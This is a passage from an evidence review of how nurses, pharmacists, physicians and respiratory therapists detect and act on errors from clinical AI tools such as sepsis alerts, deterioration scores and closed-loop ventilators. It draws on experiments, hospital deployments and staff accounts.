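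Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, reported a much larger gain at a hospital in Shanghai. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 outpatient prescriptions, 62 of which senior pharmacists had judged inappropriate. For each prescription, one pharmacist used AI and the other did not, and they swapped roles for half of the set. With AI, the share of inappropriate prescriptions they found rose from 55% to 98%, and the average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes.

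The task was probably much easier than the one in Singapore. Half of the prescriptions had at most two drugs, and most of the errors were drugs that did not fit the recorded diagnosis. The model had no data on allergies or kidney function. Because there were only two pharmacists, the size of the gain also depends heavily on who they were. A more experienced pharmacist might have needed less help.

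On its own, the model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 sound ones. The pharmacists dismissed 10 of the 15 false alarms and one correct flag. The five false alarms they accepted were their only objections to sound prescriptions when using AI. Without AI, they objected to nine sound prescriptions.

The model flagged every error, so the study could not test whether the pharmacists would notice one it missed. They would probably overlook many, since they missed 45% of errors when they worked alone, which took them twice as long. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may look too briefly at unflagged prescriptions, and recommend auditing those prescriptions regularly.

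The model may also be less reliable on problems absent from this sample. None of the prescriptions had a clinically significant drug interaction. When the researchers gave the model the official package inserts, the number of prescriptions with a false statement fell from 42 to 10, but eight of the 10 remaining false statements were about drug interactions.

### Physicians who decided before they saw the advice

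In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested 38 ICU physicians in a London simulation suite with a mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. An AI recommendation then appeared on a screen, and the physician could revise the doses. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

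The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Physicians stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%) and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe recommendations in the paper's abstract also includes physicians who asked for a senior or second opinion without stopping the dose.

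Several features of the experiment made the unsafe doses easier to catch. The physicians had no time pressure, knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on patients during treatment, and had already chosen their own doses. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may have raised the stopping rate. Even so, physicians would have let about one in six unsafe doses go ahead.

After unsafe advice, physicians wanted a colleague's second opinion in 57% of cases, up from 40% before they saw any advice. Junior physicians asked for one more often than senior physicians (70% against 28%). The experiment ended before any colleague could respond, so we do not know how many of the remaining errors a second opinion would have caught.

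A researcher also played the bedside nurse. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's decision about whether to stop the dose. Of the 38 physicians, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had stopped an unsafe dose but allowed it after the nurse persuaded them. So a second person can also lead a physician to reverse a correct decision. Because the nurse's lines were scripted, the test could not measure how often a real nurse would notice the unsafe dose.

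ICU physicians usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the dose within limits. A hospital could therefore introduce a dosing tool whose advice reaches the nurse before any physician sees it. The 83% figure would not apply there, because all the participants were physicians.

### Explanations and uncertainty displays

In the Ohio State experiment, adding annotations to explain the predictions did not significantly change the results, although developers often hope that explanations will help staff recognise bad advice. Participants followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, even when the highlighted data did not support it. Annotations alone produced smaller gains than predictions did when the AI was right, and smaller losses when it was wrong. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) reports that explanations did not consistently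 offset poor AI performance.

The London physicians saw four explanations with each recommendation, including a list of the patient data that had most influenced the AI and the predicted change in the risk of death. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the 19 physicians whose eye movements they could record. The physicians fixated on the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704 for safe advice), but nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and the sample was too small to show whether that difference was real.

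The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings did not match how much they looked at the explanations. A hospital that relies on a staff survey could therefore overestimate how much an explanation helps. The physicians also did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They apparently recognised most of the unsafe doses by comparing them with what they already knew about the patient.

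Showing uncertainty changed the pharmacists' decisions more clearly. In three of the four situations in the table above, pharmacists with the uncertainty chart followed the AI less often than those without it. This helped when the AI was wrong, but it also made them reject more of the correctly filled bottles that the AI had approved. Overall accuracy was 93.1% with the chart, 94.2% with the match display alone, and 91.3% without AI. Whether the chart is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to dispense a wrong drug than to check a correct one twice.

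The timing of AI advice may matter as much as the information presented with it. Lester and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they made their own decision first, whether the AI was right or wrong. Asking staff to decide first may therefore reduce automation bias but also lose some of the benefit of good advice. Lester and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina that compared three ways of presenting AI advice. All three improved decisions, but people learned from the AI only when they saw an explanation without a recommendation and had to reach the conclusion themselves.

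### Why the results do not rank the professions

The tasks were too different to compare the physicians, who stopped 83% of unsafe doses, with the nurses, whose judgement deteriorated severely when the AI was most misleading. The physicians had already made their own decisions, and they judged doses that researchers had designed to look inappropriate to most specialists. The nurses saw the prediction together with the data, and the researchers measured how far their concern shifted rather than how many errors they caught.

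The participants also differed in experience. About half of the physicians had worked in intensive care for at least five years, while nearly all the participants in the nursing experiment were students. The pharmacists' tasks differed from those of both groups. Comparing a pill with a photograph requires close attention but little knowledge of the patient, whereas reviewing 13 medication orders requires knowing a great deal about the patient.

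A fair comparison would give members of each profession the same wrong outputs, with the same evidence and at the same point in their reasoning. Until someone does that, a hospital has no experimental grounds for trusting one profession over another to resist bad advice. Wrong advice misled some participants from each profession, so a hospital should not treat any profession as a complete safeguard.

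### Teams and ventilators

*Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) came closest to studying a whole ICU team. The researchers observed 180 physicians and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital, in 45 teams of four, as they diagnosed and treated a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition. The AI was a closed-loop ventilator, which adapts its own settings. Every participant had used it for at least six months.

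Bienefeld and colleagues recorded what team members did immediately after looking for information. In the better-performing half of the teams, people who had consulted the ventilator were more likely than chance to then propose a new diagnosis or voice a doubt, while people who had asked a colleague were less likely than chance to do either. The researchers suggest that staff may find it easier to speak up when they can point to a machine's data, because they fear personal blame less.

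This would be encouraging for team oversight, but the order of events does not establish the cause. A nurse who already suspects a collapsed lung may check the ventilator because she is about to voice a doubt. The study had no comparison group without the adaptive ventilator. The researchers also did not plant errors in the ventilator's output, so they could not measure how many a team would catch.

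None of these experiments included respiratory therapists, so there is still no experimental estimate of how often therapists would catch a wrong ventilator setting. The Swiss teams consisted of physicians and nurses, who manage ventilators in Switzerland.

*The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, a recent review, calls the science of human-AI teams "in its infancy" and reports that people in these teams tend to exchange only brief, task-focused information. If that happens on a ward, a nurse might not mention a patient's weak cough.

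*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviewed software that can carry out several steps on its own. The review found 13 relevant reports, only two of which evaluated nurses working with the software live. In pharmacy, *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Zhang, Le and colleagues, 2026) found 265 published papers that mentioned risks to patients, but only 18 devoted at least half of their text to the subject.

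### Testing a mixed team

Results for individuals do not show how many errors a team would catch, because that depends on how often its members miss the same ones. Experiments that give nurses and pharmacists different cases cannot measure this overlap, no matter how many people take part.

A team may also fail to act on errors its members notice, because the person who notices has to speak up and the person with authority has to listen. People may check less carefully when they expect a colleague to check too, as less experienced nurses did in the double-checking trial. But the experiments may underestimate a real team because they gave every participant the same information. In an ICU, the therapist, nurse and pharmacist each know things the screen doesn't show.

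A direct test would randomly assign ICU staff to three arrangements, all with the same AI: a physician working alone, a team of four physicians, and a team made up of a physician, a nurse, a pharmacist and a respiratory therapist. Without the all-physician teams, researchers could not tell whether a mixed team did better because of its different professions or because it had four people.

Researchers would need to include some errors that anyone could detect by reading the record. Detecting others should require a bedside observation, such as a weak cough, or specialist knowledge, such as how kidney failure prolongs the effect of a sedative. If detecting every error required knowledge that only a nurse, pharmacist or therapist had, the design would guarantee that the mixed team did better. Most outputs should be correct, so that researchers could also count needless objections and the delays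 they cause.

Each person would privately record a judgement of the AI's output before the team discussed it. These records would show how often different professions missed the same error. If someone noticed an error and the team still accepted it, the researchers would know the problem lay in the discussion. Some teams should skip the private step, because making a judgement before the discussion might itself help people resist bad advice.

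Such a trial would have to be large. Distinguishing a catch rate of 80% from one of 90%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, would require about 200 wrong outputs per arrangement. If each team faced four of them and results within a team were mildly correlated (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the trial would need about 65 teams per arrangement, compared with 45 teams in the whole Swiss study.

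A cheaper first step would be to give the same cases to physicians, nurses, pharmacists and therapists separately and count how often they miss the same errors. This could not show whether they would persuade one another.

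## What happened when hospitals put AI into use

Hospitals have introduced clinical AI without waiting for such a trial. They usually change how staff work at the same time, for example by deciding who watches the alerts and who calls whom. If patients then do better, the cause could be the model, the new teamwork or both.

Alerts without a planned response did little in early trials. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of warning tools, describes a 2013 randomised trial with 19,116 patients at one US hospital. The alerts seldom flagged patients who stayed well, but notifying a nurse manager did not change how many flagged patients went to intensive care or died. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, cite another trial in which the alerts went to a rapid response team and transfers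 to intensive care did not fall significantly either.

*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, suggests a reason. Someone has to collect the data, interpret them, tell a colleague and treat the patient, and a more accurate model improves only one of these steps.

### A score built from nurses' charting

Sarah Rossetti, a nursing and informatics researcher at Columbia University, led the trial of CONCERN, an early warning system that infers risk from how nurses chart. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, nurses note their concerns throughout the electronic record, but colleagues rarely read them. With a paper chart, a worried nurse could put a coloured sheet at the front.

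The CONCERN software looks for things nurses do when they are worried, rather than asking them how worried they are, as the Mayo Clinic researchers did. Every hour, it analyses the past 24 hours of a patient's record for signs that nurses are watching the patient more closely than the unit requires. Rossetti (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives the example of a nurse who takes vital signs every two hours when unit policy asks for them every six. Another nurse might hold back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is near 60 instead of the usual 90. Checks at unusual times of day are also signs it looks for.

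The software turns these signs into a green, yellow or red score for the risk that, within 24 hours, the patient will develop sepsis, have a cardiac arrest, go to intensive care unexpectedly or die. All nurses and prescribers on the unit see the colour in the patient list that opens when they log in. They can click on it to see which factors produced the score and how it has changed over up to 72 hours. The score does not interrupt anyone, so the staff decide whether a physician comes to the bedside when it is red.

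In a year-long trial with more than 60,000 patients, researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to CONCERN or usual care. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, patients in the CONCERN units had a more than 35% lower risk of death, a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, and hospital stays more than half a day shorter. The 35% is a relative reduction, so if 20 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise die, it would mean about seven fewer deaths.

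Patients monitored with CONCERN were also about 25% more likely to be moved to intensive care, although the trial's 2021 protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed fewer unplanned transfers among its aims. Since the death rate was lower, the increase may mean that staff moved patients while treatment could still help. A hospital with few free intensive care beds might therefore benefit less.

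Because the researchers randomised units, introducing CONCERN probably caused the fall in deaths. Besides providing the model, the researchers held planning sessions with hospital leaders and staff, and trained nurses and prescribers with presentations, pocket cards and posters. The trial compared this whole package with usual care, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the score.

Nurses may also have changed their charting. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, suggests in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* that the system could encourage nurses to show their worry through the record, and she does not regard this as a flaw. She also notes that charting habits vary between units and that nurses on a busy shift may enter vital signs late. The record also reflects more than the nurse's own concern, since a relative may have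 fetched the nurse or a physician may have asked for more measurements.

A CONCERN score depends partly on the nurse's judgement. If she overlooks a change in the patient, she charts as usual, and the score may stay green. A physician who takes the green score as confirmation that the nurse is right is counting the same judgement twice. A green score might also lead a nurse to check less often, which would help keep it green. Rossetti's team had planned to revise the model every three months in case charting habits changed in response to it. After an interim analysis at the first site, they decided no update was necessary and used the same version throughout.

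The trial did not measure how often staff caught a wrong score. Rossetti defined a system performance error as a failure to produce the hourly score, so a green score for a patient who was about to collapse did not count as an error.

Adding the patient's clinical data could make such a score less dependent on the nurse. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) compared models that predicted cardiac arrest or death 12 hours ahead. It scored them on the F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most events and raises few false alarms. The model scored 0.16 with clinical data alone, 0.19 with nurses' charting patterns alone, and 0.25 with both. The gain suggests that charting patterns and clinical data contain partly different information. Even the best score is low,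 since a model that found a quarter of the events and was right in a quarter of its alerts would also score 0.25.

### An alert to nurse and physician together

Stanford Hospital's alert predates the CONCERN results and requires more of the people who receive it. The model behind it comes from Epic, which makes electronic record software. Every 15 minutes, it combines 31 measures from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches 65, the patient's nurse and physician both receive an alert.

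*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps. The nurse and the physician each judge whether the alert fits the patient, and either can call a short meeting, or huddle. In the huddle, they agree on the likely reason for the deterioration and check the patient's vital signs, breathing, intravenous access and wishes about resuscitation. They decide whether to change the treatment and what to do if the patient gets worse, then record the plan. The hospital does not prescribe a particular treatment.

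The alert is often wrong. In a test on 6,232 hospital stays, 152 patients had an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a rapid response call. At the cut-off of 65, the model flagged about 20% of these events 6 to 18 hours ahead, and about 20% of its alerts were correct, which means roughly 30 true alerts, 120 false ones and 120 missed events. The designers therefore told staff that a flagged patient had a one in five chance of such an event. They hid the exact score because the model was not accurate enough to show that a patient at 80 was in more danger than a patient at 70.

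Gallo and colleagues evaluated the alert on four general medical units in 2021 and 2022. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below an arbitrary cut-off, in this case a score of 65. A patient whose highest score is 64 is much like one whose highest score is 66, but only the second patient's team receives an alert. If bad outcomes drop suddenly at 65, the alert and the response to it are the likely cause. The main analysis covered 963 patients within seven points of the cut-off.

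| Outcome | Change at the cut-off (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response call, ICU transfer or cardiac arrest | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| ICU transfer | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

Only the combined result is statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers included patients whose scores were more than nine points from the cut-off of 65. They found no significant drop at the cut-off among patients whose teams received no alerts, which supports the design. The result applies only to patients near the cut-off, and staff may recognise much sicker patients without an alert.

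Staff decide when to make a rapid response call or transfer a patient to intensive care. Calls and transfers can fall because a huddle led to early treatment and patients no longer needed them, or because it falsely reassured the team. Transfers appeared to fall at Stanford and rose in the CONCERN trial, yet both research teams treated their results as favourable. The number of transfers is therefore a poor measure of whether staff are catching more errors. Deaths would be a better measure, but the Stanford study was too small to detect a moderate change in them.

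Gallo and colleagues say they evaluated the model, the alert and the huddle as a package. Ron Li, the study's senior author, emphasised the huddle, describing the intervention in *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration to boost patient care* (Armitage, 2024) as "basically a conversation that otherwise may not have happened". If the benefit comes from the conversation, a simpler trigger, such as a high worry score from the nurse, might work just as well. The study could not test this because it had no group of patients whose teams held huddles without the model.

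The hospital's original plan would have come closer to measuring what nurses add. Holdsworth and colleagues intended to send the alert to physicians alone at first and then include nurses, one unit at a time. Since the model would stay the same, any further improvement could be due to the nurses' involvement. Gallo and colleagues evaluated units where both professions received the alert, so their results cannot show whether alerting physicians alone would have worked as well.

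### Nurses who screen the alerts

The emergency department at Duke University Hospital used Sepsis Watch, a system that estimated every hour how likely each patient was to meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that the system's developers used data from 42,000 hospital stays, and that clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the workflow together. Nurses monitored a list of patients in a web application. When a patient was at high risk, they telephoned the emergency physician, who decided whether to treat.

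The department had about 80,000 visits a year, or 220 a day. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review, reports that in a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and seven were at high risk. A nurse can look through about 20 records a day, but an emergency physician could hardly monitor 220 visits while treating patients.

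The published figures do not show whether this arrangement helped. The review credits Sepsis Watch with better treatment, citing *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). But the figures it gives, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, describe care before the system started. Other researchers later tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health. That test can show whether the predictions are accurate elsewhere, but not whether the nurses' telephone calls improve care.

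Misleading predictions caused participants in the Ohio State experiment to make mistakes, and a nurse who screens patients from a list is in much the same position. The nurse's telephone call gives someone who can see the patient a chance to correct the error, but only if the nurse decides to call.

Another hospital system sent its sepsis alerts to nurses who were already treating the patient. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) reports that emergency physicians may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and would see an alert only when they opened that patient's chart, while nurses open charts more often. The nurses decided whether each alert justified involving a physician, and passed on about 55%.

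Deaths fell after this system began, and patients whose alerts reached a physician were more likely to receive antibiotics on time. The nurses may have improved care by filtering out false alerts. They may also have passed on mainly the alerts for patients who were obviously ill and would have received antibiotics quickly anyway. To tell whether the nurses filtered well, researchers would need to know how many patients had sepsis among the 45% whose alerts did not reach a physician.

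At Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, nurses in a remote centre screen deterioration alerts by reviewing patients' records. They then telephone a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and involves the physician. Gallo and colleagues point out that the 2020 evaluation of this programme, which included 43,949 patients, used a type of comparison that is prone to bias.

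Nurses can also use a risk score before anything has gone wrong. Charge nurses, who run a shift on a ward, used scores from a Canadian system called CHARTwatch when assigning nurses to patients, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review. This gives the sickest patients more attention, but it also means an error in the model affects how closely nurses watch a patient all day.

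### Studies that compare answered and unanswered alerts

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system at Johns Hopkins, that covered more than 590,000 hospital visits. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts staff acted on within three hours than among patients whose alerts they did not act on in that time.

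Earlier treatment could explain the difference, but staff may also respond faster when the ward is quiet, the diagnosis is clear, or the patient is easier to treat. This comparison cannot show what would have happened without the alert, because every patient in it had one.

A more recent study has the same problem. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert and compared the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the second (about 31).

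Part of this difference could come from how the patients were grouped. Patients in the first group had to avoid cardiac arrest at least until someone reached them. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, would belong to the second group. The study still shows that about half of the alerts for cardiac arrest risk led to no reassessment or treatment within a day.

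### A failure that single cases do not reveal

Epic also sells a model that predicts sepsis, and many hospitals put it into use before independent researchers had tested it. When those researchers tested it, the model detected only 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct, as Hadweh and colleagues report. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures apply to an earlier version.

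If 70 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the model would flag 23 of them, miss 47, and raise about 170 false alerts.

Staff would notice false alerts, but good models also raise many of them. Missed cases are harder to notice because when a physician diagnoses sepsis from the patient's symptoms and starts treatment, nobody has a reason to check whether the software should have raised an alert.

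Even an attentive nurse who kept count would see too few cases to judge a model's accuracy. If nurses each look after three patients with sepsis in a month, a model that detects 33% of cases will flag at least two of the three for about 26% of nurses. A much better model that detects 80% of cases will miss at least two of the three for about 10% of nurses. If a nurse from each of these groups compared their experiences, they could easily conclude that the worse model was the better one.

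Adding a pharmacist or a respiratory therapist to the ward team would not solve this, because they see much the same few patients. Someone has to list every patient who had sepsis, including those without an alert, and compare the list with the model's output. Stanford ran a similar check on Epic's deterioration model before using it. According to Holdsworth and colleagues, Epic's own tests included events that came very soon after the prediction. Stanford counted only events 6 to 18 hours later, because its clinicians judged that a shorter warning would leave too little time to help.

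### Ventilators that adjust themselves

A closed-loop ventilator can adjust its settings without a clinician first responding to an alert. The largest recent trial of one is ACTiVE, published as *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026). It tested INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode that can control most settings and guide much of the weaning. The table is based on *ACTiVE*, The Bottom Line's review of the trial.

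| What the machine adjusts | What it responds to | What staff decide |
|---|---|---|
| Size and rate of breaths | Carbon dioxide in exhaled air | Target range for the patient's condition |
| Oxygen concentration | Oxygen saturation, from a sensor on the skin | Target range |
| Pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths | Oxygen saturation | Target range, or the pressure itself |
| Support during weaning | The patient's own breathing and stability | Whether the machine may test breathing with minimal support |

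At the start, staff choose targets to suit the patient. Patients with a brain injury, for example, need a higher oxygen saturation and tighter control of carbon dioxide, and staff set the pressure between breaths by hand. Staff can override the targets at any time. During weaning, the machine gradually reduces its support and restores it if the patient breathes too little or becomes unstable. The clinician still decides when to remove the breathing tube, because the machine cannot remove it.

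The ventilator relies on its sensors, but carbon monoxide poisoning and sickle cell disease can make the oxygen reading unreliable. The trial excluded patients with these conditions. If staff used the mode for one of them, the ventilator could follow a false reading while working as designed. A nurse, therapist or physician who knows the patient's history would have to recognise the problem and take over the oxygen setting.

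ACTiVE took place in seven ICUs in the Netherlands and Switzerland, and its main analysis covered 1,201 patients. Over 28 days, patients on closed-loop ventilation had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator, compared with 16.3 days on conventional ventilation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Death rates at 28 days were also similar, at 37.2% and 36.5%. Fewer patients in the closed-loop group had severe low oxygen (16.0% against 21.1%), but the researchers compared many outcomes, so this difference could be due to chance.

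This trial separates the effect of the machine from that of the teamwork better than the studies of alerts do. Staff followed the same protocols for sedation and weaning in both groups, so the main difference was whether staff or the closed-loop system adjusted the ventilator. Staff also treated the conventional group carefully, checking at least three times a day whether patients could move to supported breathing. According to NEJM Clinician, closed-loop systems shortened ventilation in an earlier meta-analysis, but most of those studies were small or took place in ICUs with variable practices. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from replacing inconsistent care, which a good protocol could also do.

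The outcomes reported for ACTiVE do not include the workload of nurses, physicians or respiratory therapists. The Bottom Line suggests that automation could reduce the need for staff input, and calls for research on workload. A small 2013 trial, *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, gives some idea of the possible effect. In it, 24 patients with severe lung injury received one form of ventilation or the other for 48 hours. Staff made a median of two manual adjustments with the automated mode and 17 with the conventional one.

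With fewer adjustments to make, staff have more time for other work, but they also have 15 fewer reasons in two days to look at the ventilator and perhaps at the patient. It is unknown whether they notice fewer problems as a result. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, the protocol for another trial, includes the ICU team's workload among the outcomes. A full answer would also require counting the machine's errors and recording who found them.

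### Decisions that respiratory therapists already make

In North America, respiratory therapists make many weaning decisions under written protocols. Once a physician orders weaning by protocol, the therapist checks at set times whether the patient meets the criteria and, if so, starts a breathing trial with little or no ventilator support. The therapist does not need a new order for each step.

In ACTiVE, a patient passed a conventional breathing trial after at least 30 minutes with fewer than 35 breaths a minute, an oxygen saturation above 90%, a rise of less than 20% in heart rate and blood pressure, and no anxiety or sweating. When a therapist runs the protocol, they restore the previous ventilator support if the patient fails. If the patient passes, the therapist usually tells the physician, who decides whether to remove the tube.

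Under such a protocol, the physician has already delegated part of the decision, within set limits. Closed-loop ventilation delegates some of the same steps to a machine. INTELLiVENT can automatically run a breathing trial of about 30 minutes and stop it if the patient does not cope. But a ventilator cannot detect anxiety, sweating or a weakening cough. A therapist can notice all three and delay the next step even when every number is acceptable. A hospital that replaces a therapist-run protocol with an automated one should therefore check whether the therapist still examines the patient at the same points.

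Tools that predict when a patient is ready to be weaned from a ventilator leave the decision to staff, but researchers have seldom recorded what staff did with the prediction. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (Gupta, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) found only six studies that compared AI decision support with a control group in clinical use, four of them about weaning. None of the six reported whether the AI had made errors. Only one described its users, and it tested a decision aid about the patient's chances of survival that relatives completed. The studies of weaning tools therefore do not show what part respiratory therapists played.

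The largest of the six studies covered 2,536 patients at a hospital in Taiwan and tested a two-stage weaning model of the kind described earlier. After the hospital introduced the tool, patients spent 0.65 fewer days on the ventilator (not quite statistically significant) and 3.9 fewer days in hospital. The study compared patients treated before and after the change, between 2019 and 2023, so the pandemic or other changes in care could have affected the result. In an earlier study at the same hospital, only a quarter of the ICU physicians surveyed said they used such a tool regularly. If use remained that low, the predictions are unlikely to explain all of the shorter stay. The tool's dashboard might have influenced staff outside the survey, but to test this, the researchers would have had to record who consulted it.

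### Order review in the hospital pharmacy

Much less evidence has been published on how hospital pharmacists use AI in daily order review. Unlike the researchers in Singapore and Shanghai, a hospital does not know in advance which orders are wrong. It can easily record which orders the software flags, which of those the pharmacist questions and which the physician then changes, but these records do not show how many wrong orders the software failed to flag.

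The gap matters most if busy pharmacists look only briefly at unflagged orders, as the Shanghai researchers warned they might. The regular audits the researchers recommended would need a fairly large random sample of orders, which pharmacists would review in full without knowing the software's rating. If 1% of unflagged orders contain a serious error, pharmacists would need to review about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

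Software that speeds up order review may give pharmacists time to join ward rounds. Injuries from drug errors could then fall even if the software's advice prevented none. In Boston, such injuries fell after a pharmacist joined the ICU round, with no AI involved.

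## What bedside staff report

A pharmacy's records show which orders a pharmacist questioned, but not which doubts the pharmacist kept quiet about. An alert log does not show when a nurse followed an alert against her own judgement. Someone has to ask staff about such cases. Staff cannot say what share of AI errors they catch, because they do not know what they missed, but they can describe what happens after someone notices an error, which most of the experiments did not examine.

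### A sepsis alert and a patient on dialysis

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* tells the story of Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years ago he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While Hart listened to the ambulance report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to take her to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

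Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys could not remove excess fluid. He warned that the usual large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the sepsis alert, and Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that would raise her blood pressure without adding fluid.

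The charge nurse had the authority to direct Hart's work. Hart could refuse to give a treatment he thought dangerous, but he could not order a different one, so his refusal alone would have left the woman's low blood pressure untreated. The physician could change the treatment, but became involved only because he or she was within earshot. A hospital that relied on such objections would need a dependable way to bring in someone who could act on them. Leape's team in Boston had already traced some drug errors to the lack of a workable procedure for disputes.

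The sepsis alert may have been correct. Hart saw danger in giving the standard treatment to a patient with failing kidneys, which the protocol and the charge nurse's instruction called for after the alert. If the woman did have sepsis, an audit of the model would have counted the alert as a success.

The article includes only the nurse's account, not the charge nurse's or the physician's, and leaves out whether the woman had sepsis or how she fared afterwards. Nobody can know what the fluids would have done to her, and deciding how much fluid a patient on dialysis can tolerate requires judgement. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case and that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. Nurses who wrongly refused to treat a patient are less likely to tell a reporter about it, so readers cannot judge from published stories how often nurses are right. If Hart's account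 is accurate, it shows that a nurse can spot a danger and say so clearly without changing the decision.

### Noticing, speaking and being heard

An objection can protect a patient only if someone notices the problem and mentions it, and a person with authority acts. Suppose a nurse notices 80% of a tool's dangerous errors, speaks up about 70% of those she notices, and persuades the person in charge 60% of the time. She would prevent about 34% of the errors (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6). Training her to notice 90% of the errors would raise the total to 38%. If the hospital instead acted on 90% of her objections, the total would be 50%.

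These numbers are invented, but they show why a hospital cannot infer how well its staff will correct AI errors from how well they detect them. Most participants in the experiments gave their judgements directly to the researchers and did not have to contradict a superior. Some evidence about the last step comes from the Mayo Clinic, where a prescriber came to the bedside in fewer than half of the cases in which a nurse's worry became serious during a shift.

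### Dismissing an alert without discussing it

A nurse who doubts an alert can also dismiss it without telling anyone. For *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (2026), Clej, Fizedean and colleagues asked 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, how likely they were to do this or to change the recommendation. The hospital was gradually introducing software that scored patients' risk, reordered nurses' task lists and suggested text for notes. Unit leaders distributed the questionnaire at handover meetings between January and March 2025, and 88% of the nurses approached completed it.

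The questionnaire also measured alert fatigue, a loss of responsiveness after too many alerts, and moral distress, the strain of knowing the right action but feeling unable to take it. Another scale measured psychological safety, the belief that team members can question decisions and admit uncertainty without suffering for it. The researchers identified three groups from these answers and others about workload, resilience and sleep.

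| Group | Nurses | Strain from work | Psychological safety | Intention to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trusting | 64 (27%) | Lowest | Highest | Lowest |
| Balanced | 98 (41%) | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Resistant | 77 (32%) | Highest | Lowest | Highest |

The data do not fully support the group names. The researchers formed the groups from measures of strain and support, then named them after comparing the groups' answers about AI. They did not test whether "over-trusting" nurses accepted wrong alerts. Those nurses were the least strained in the hospital and felt safest in their teams, so they may simply have been content to consider each alert.

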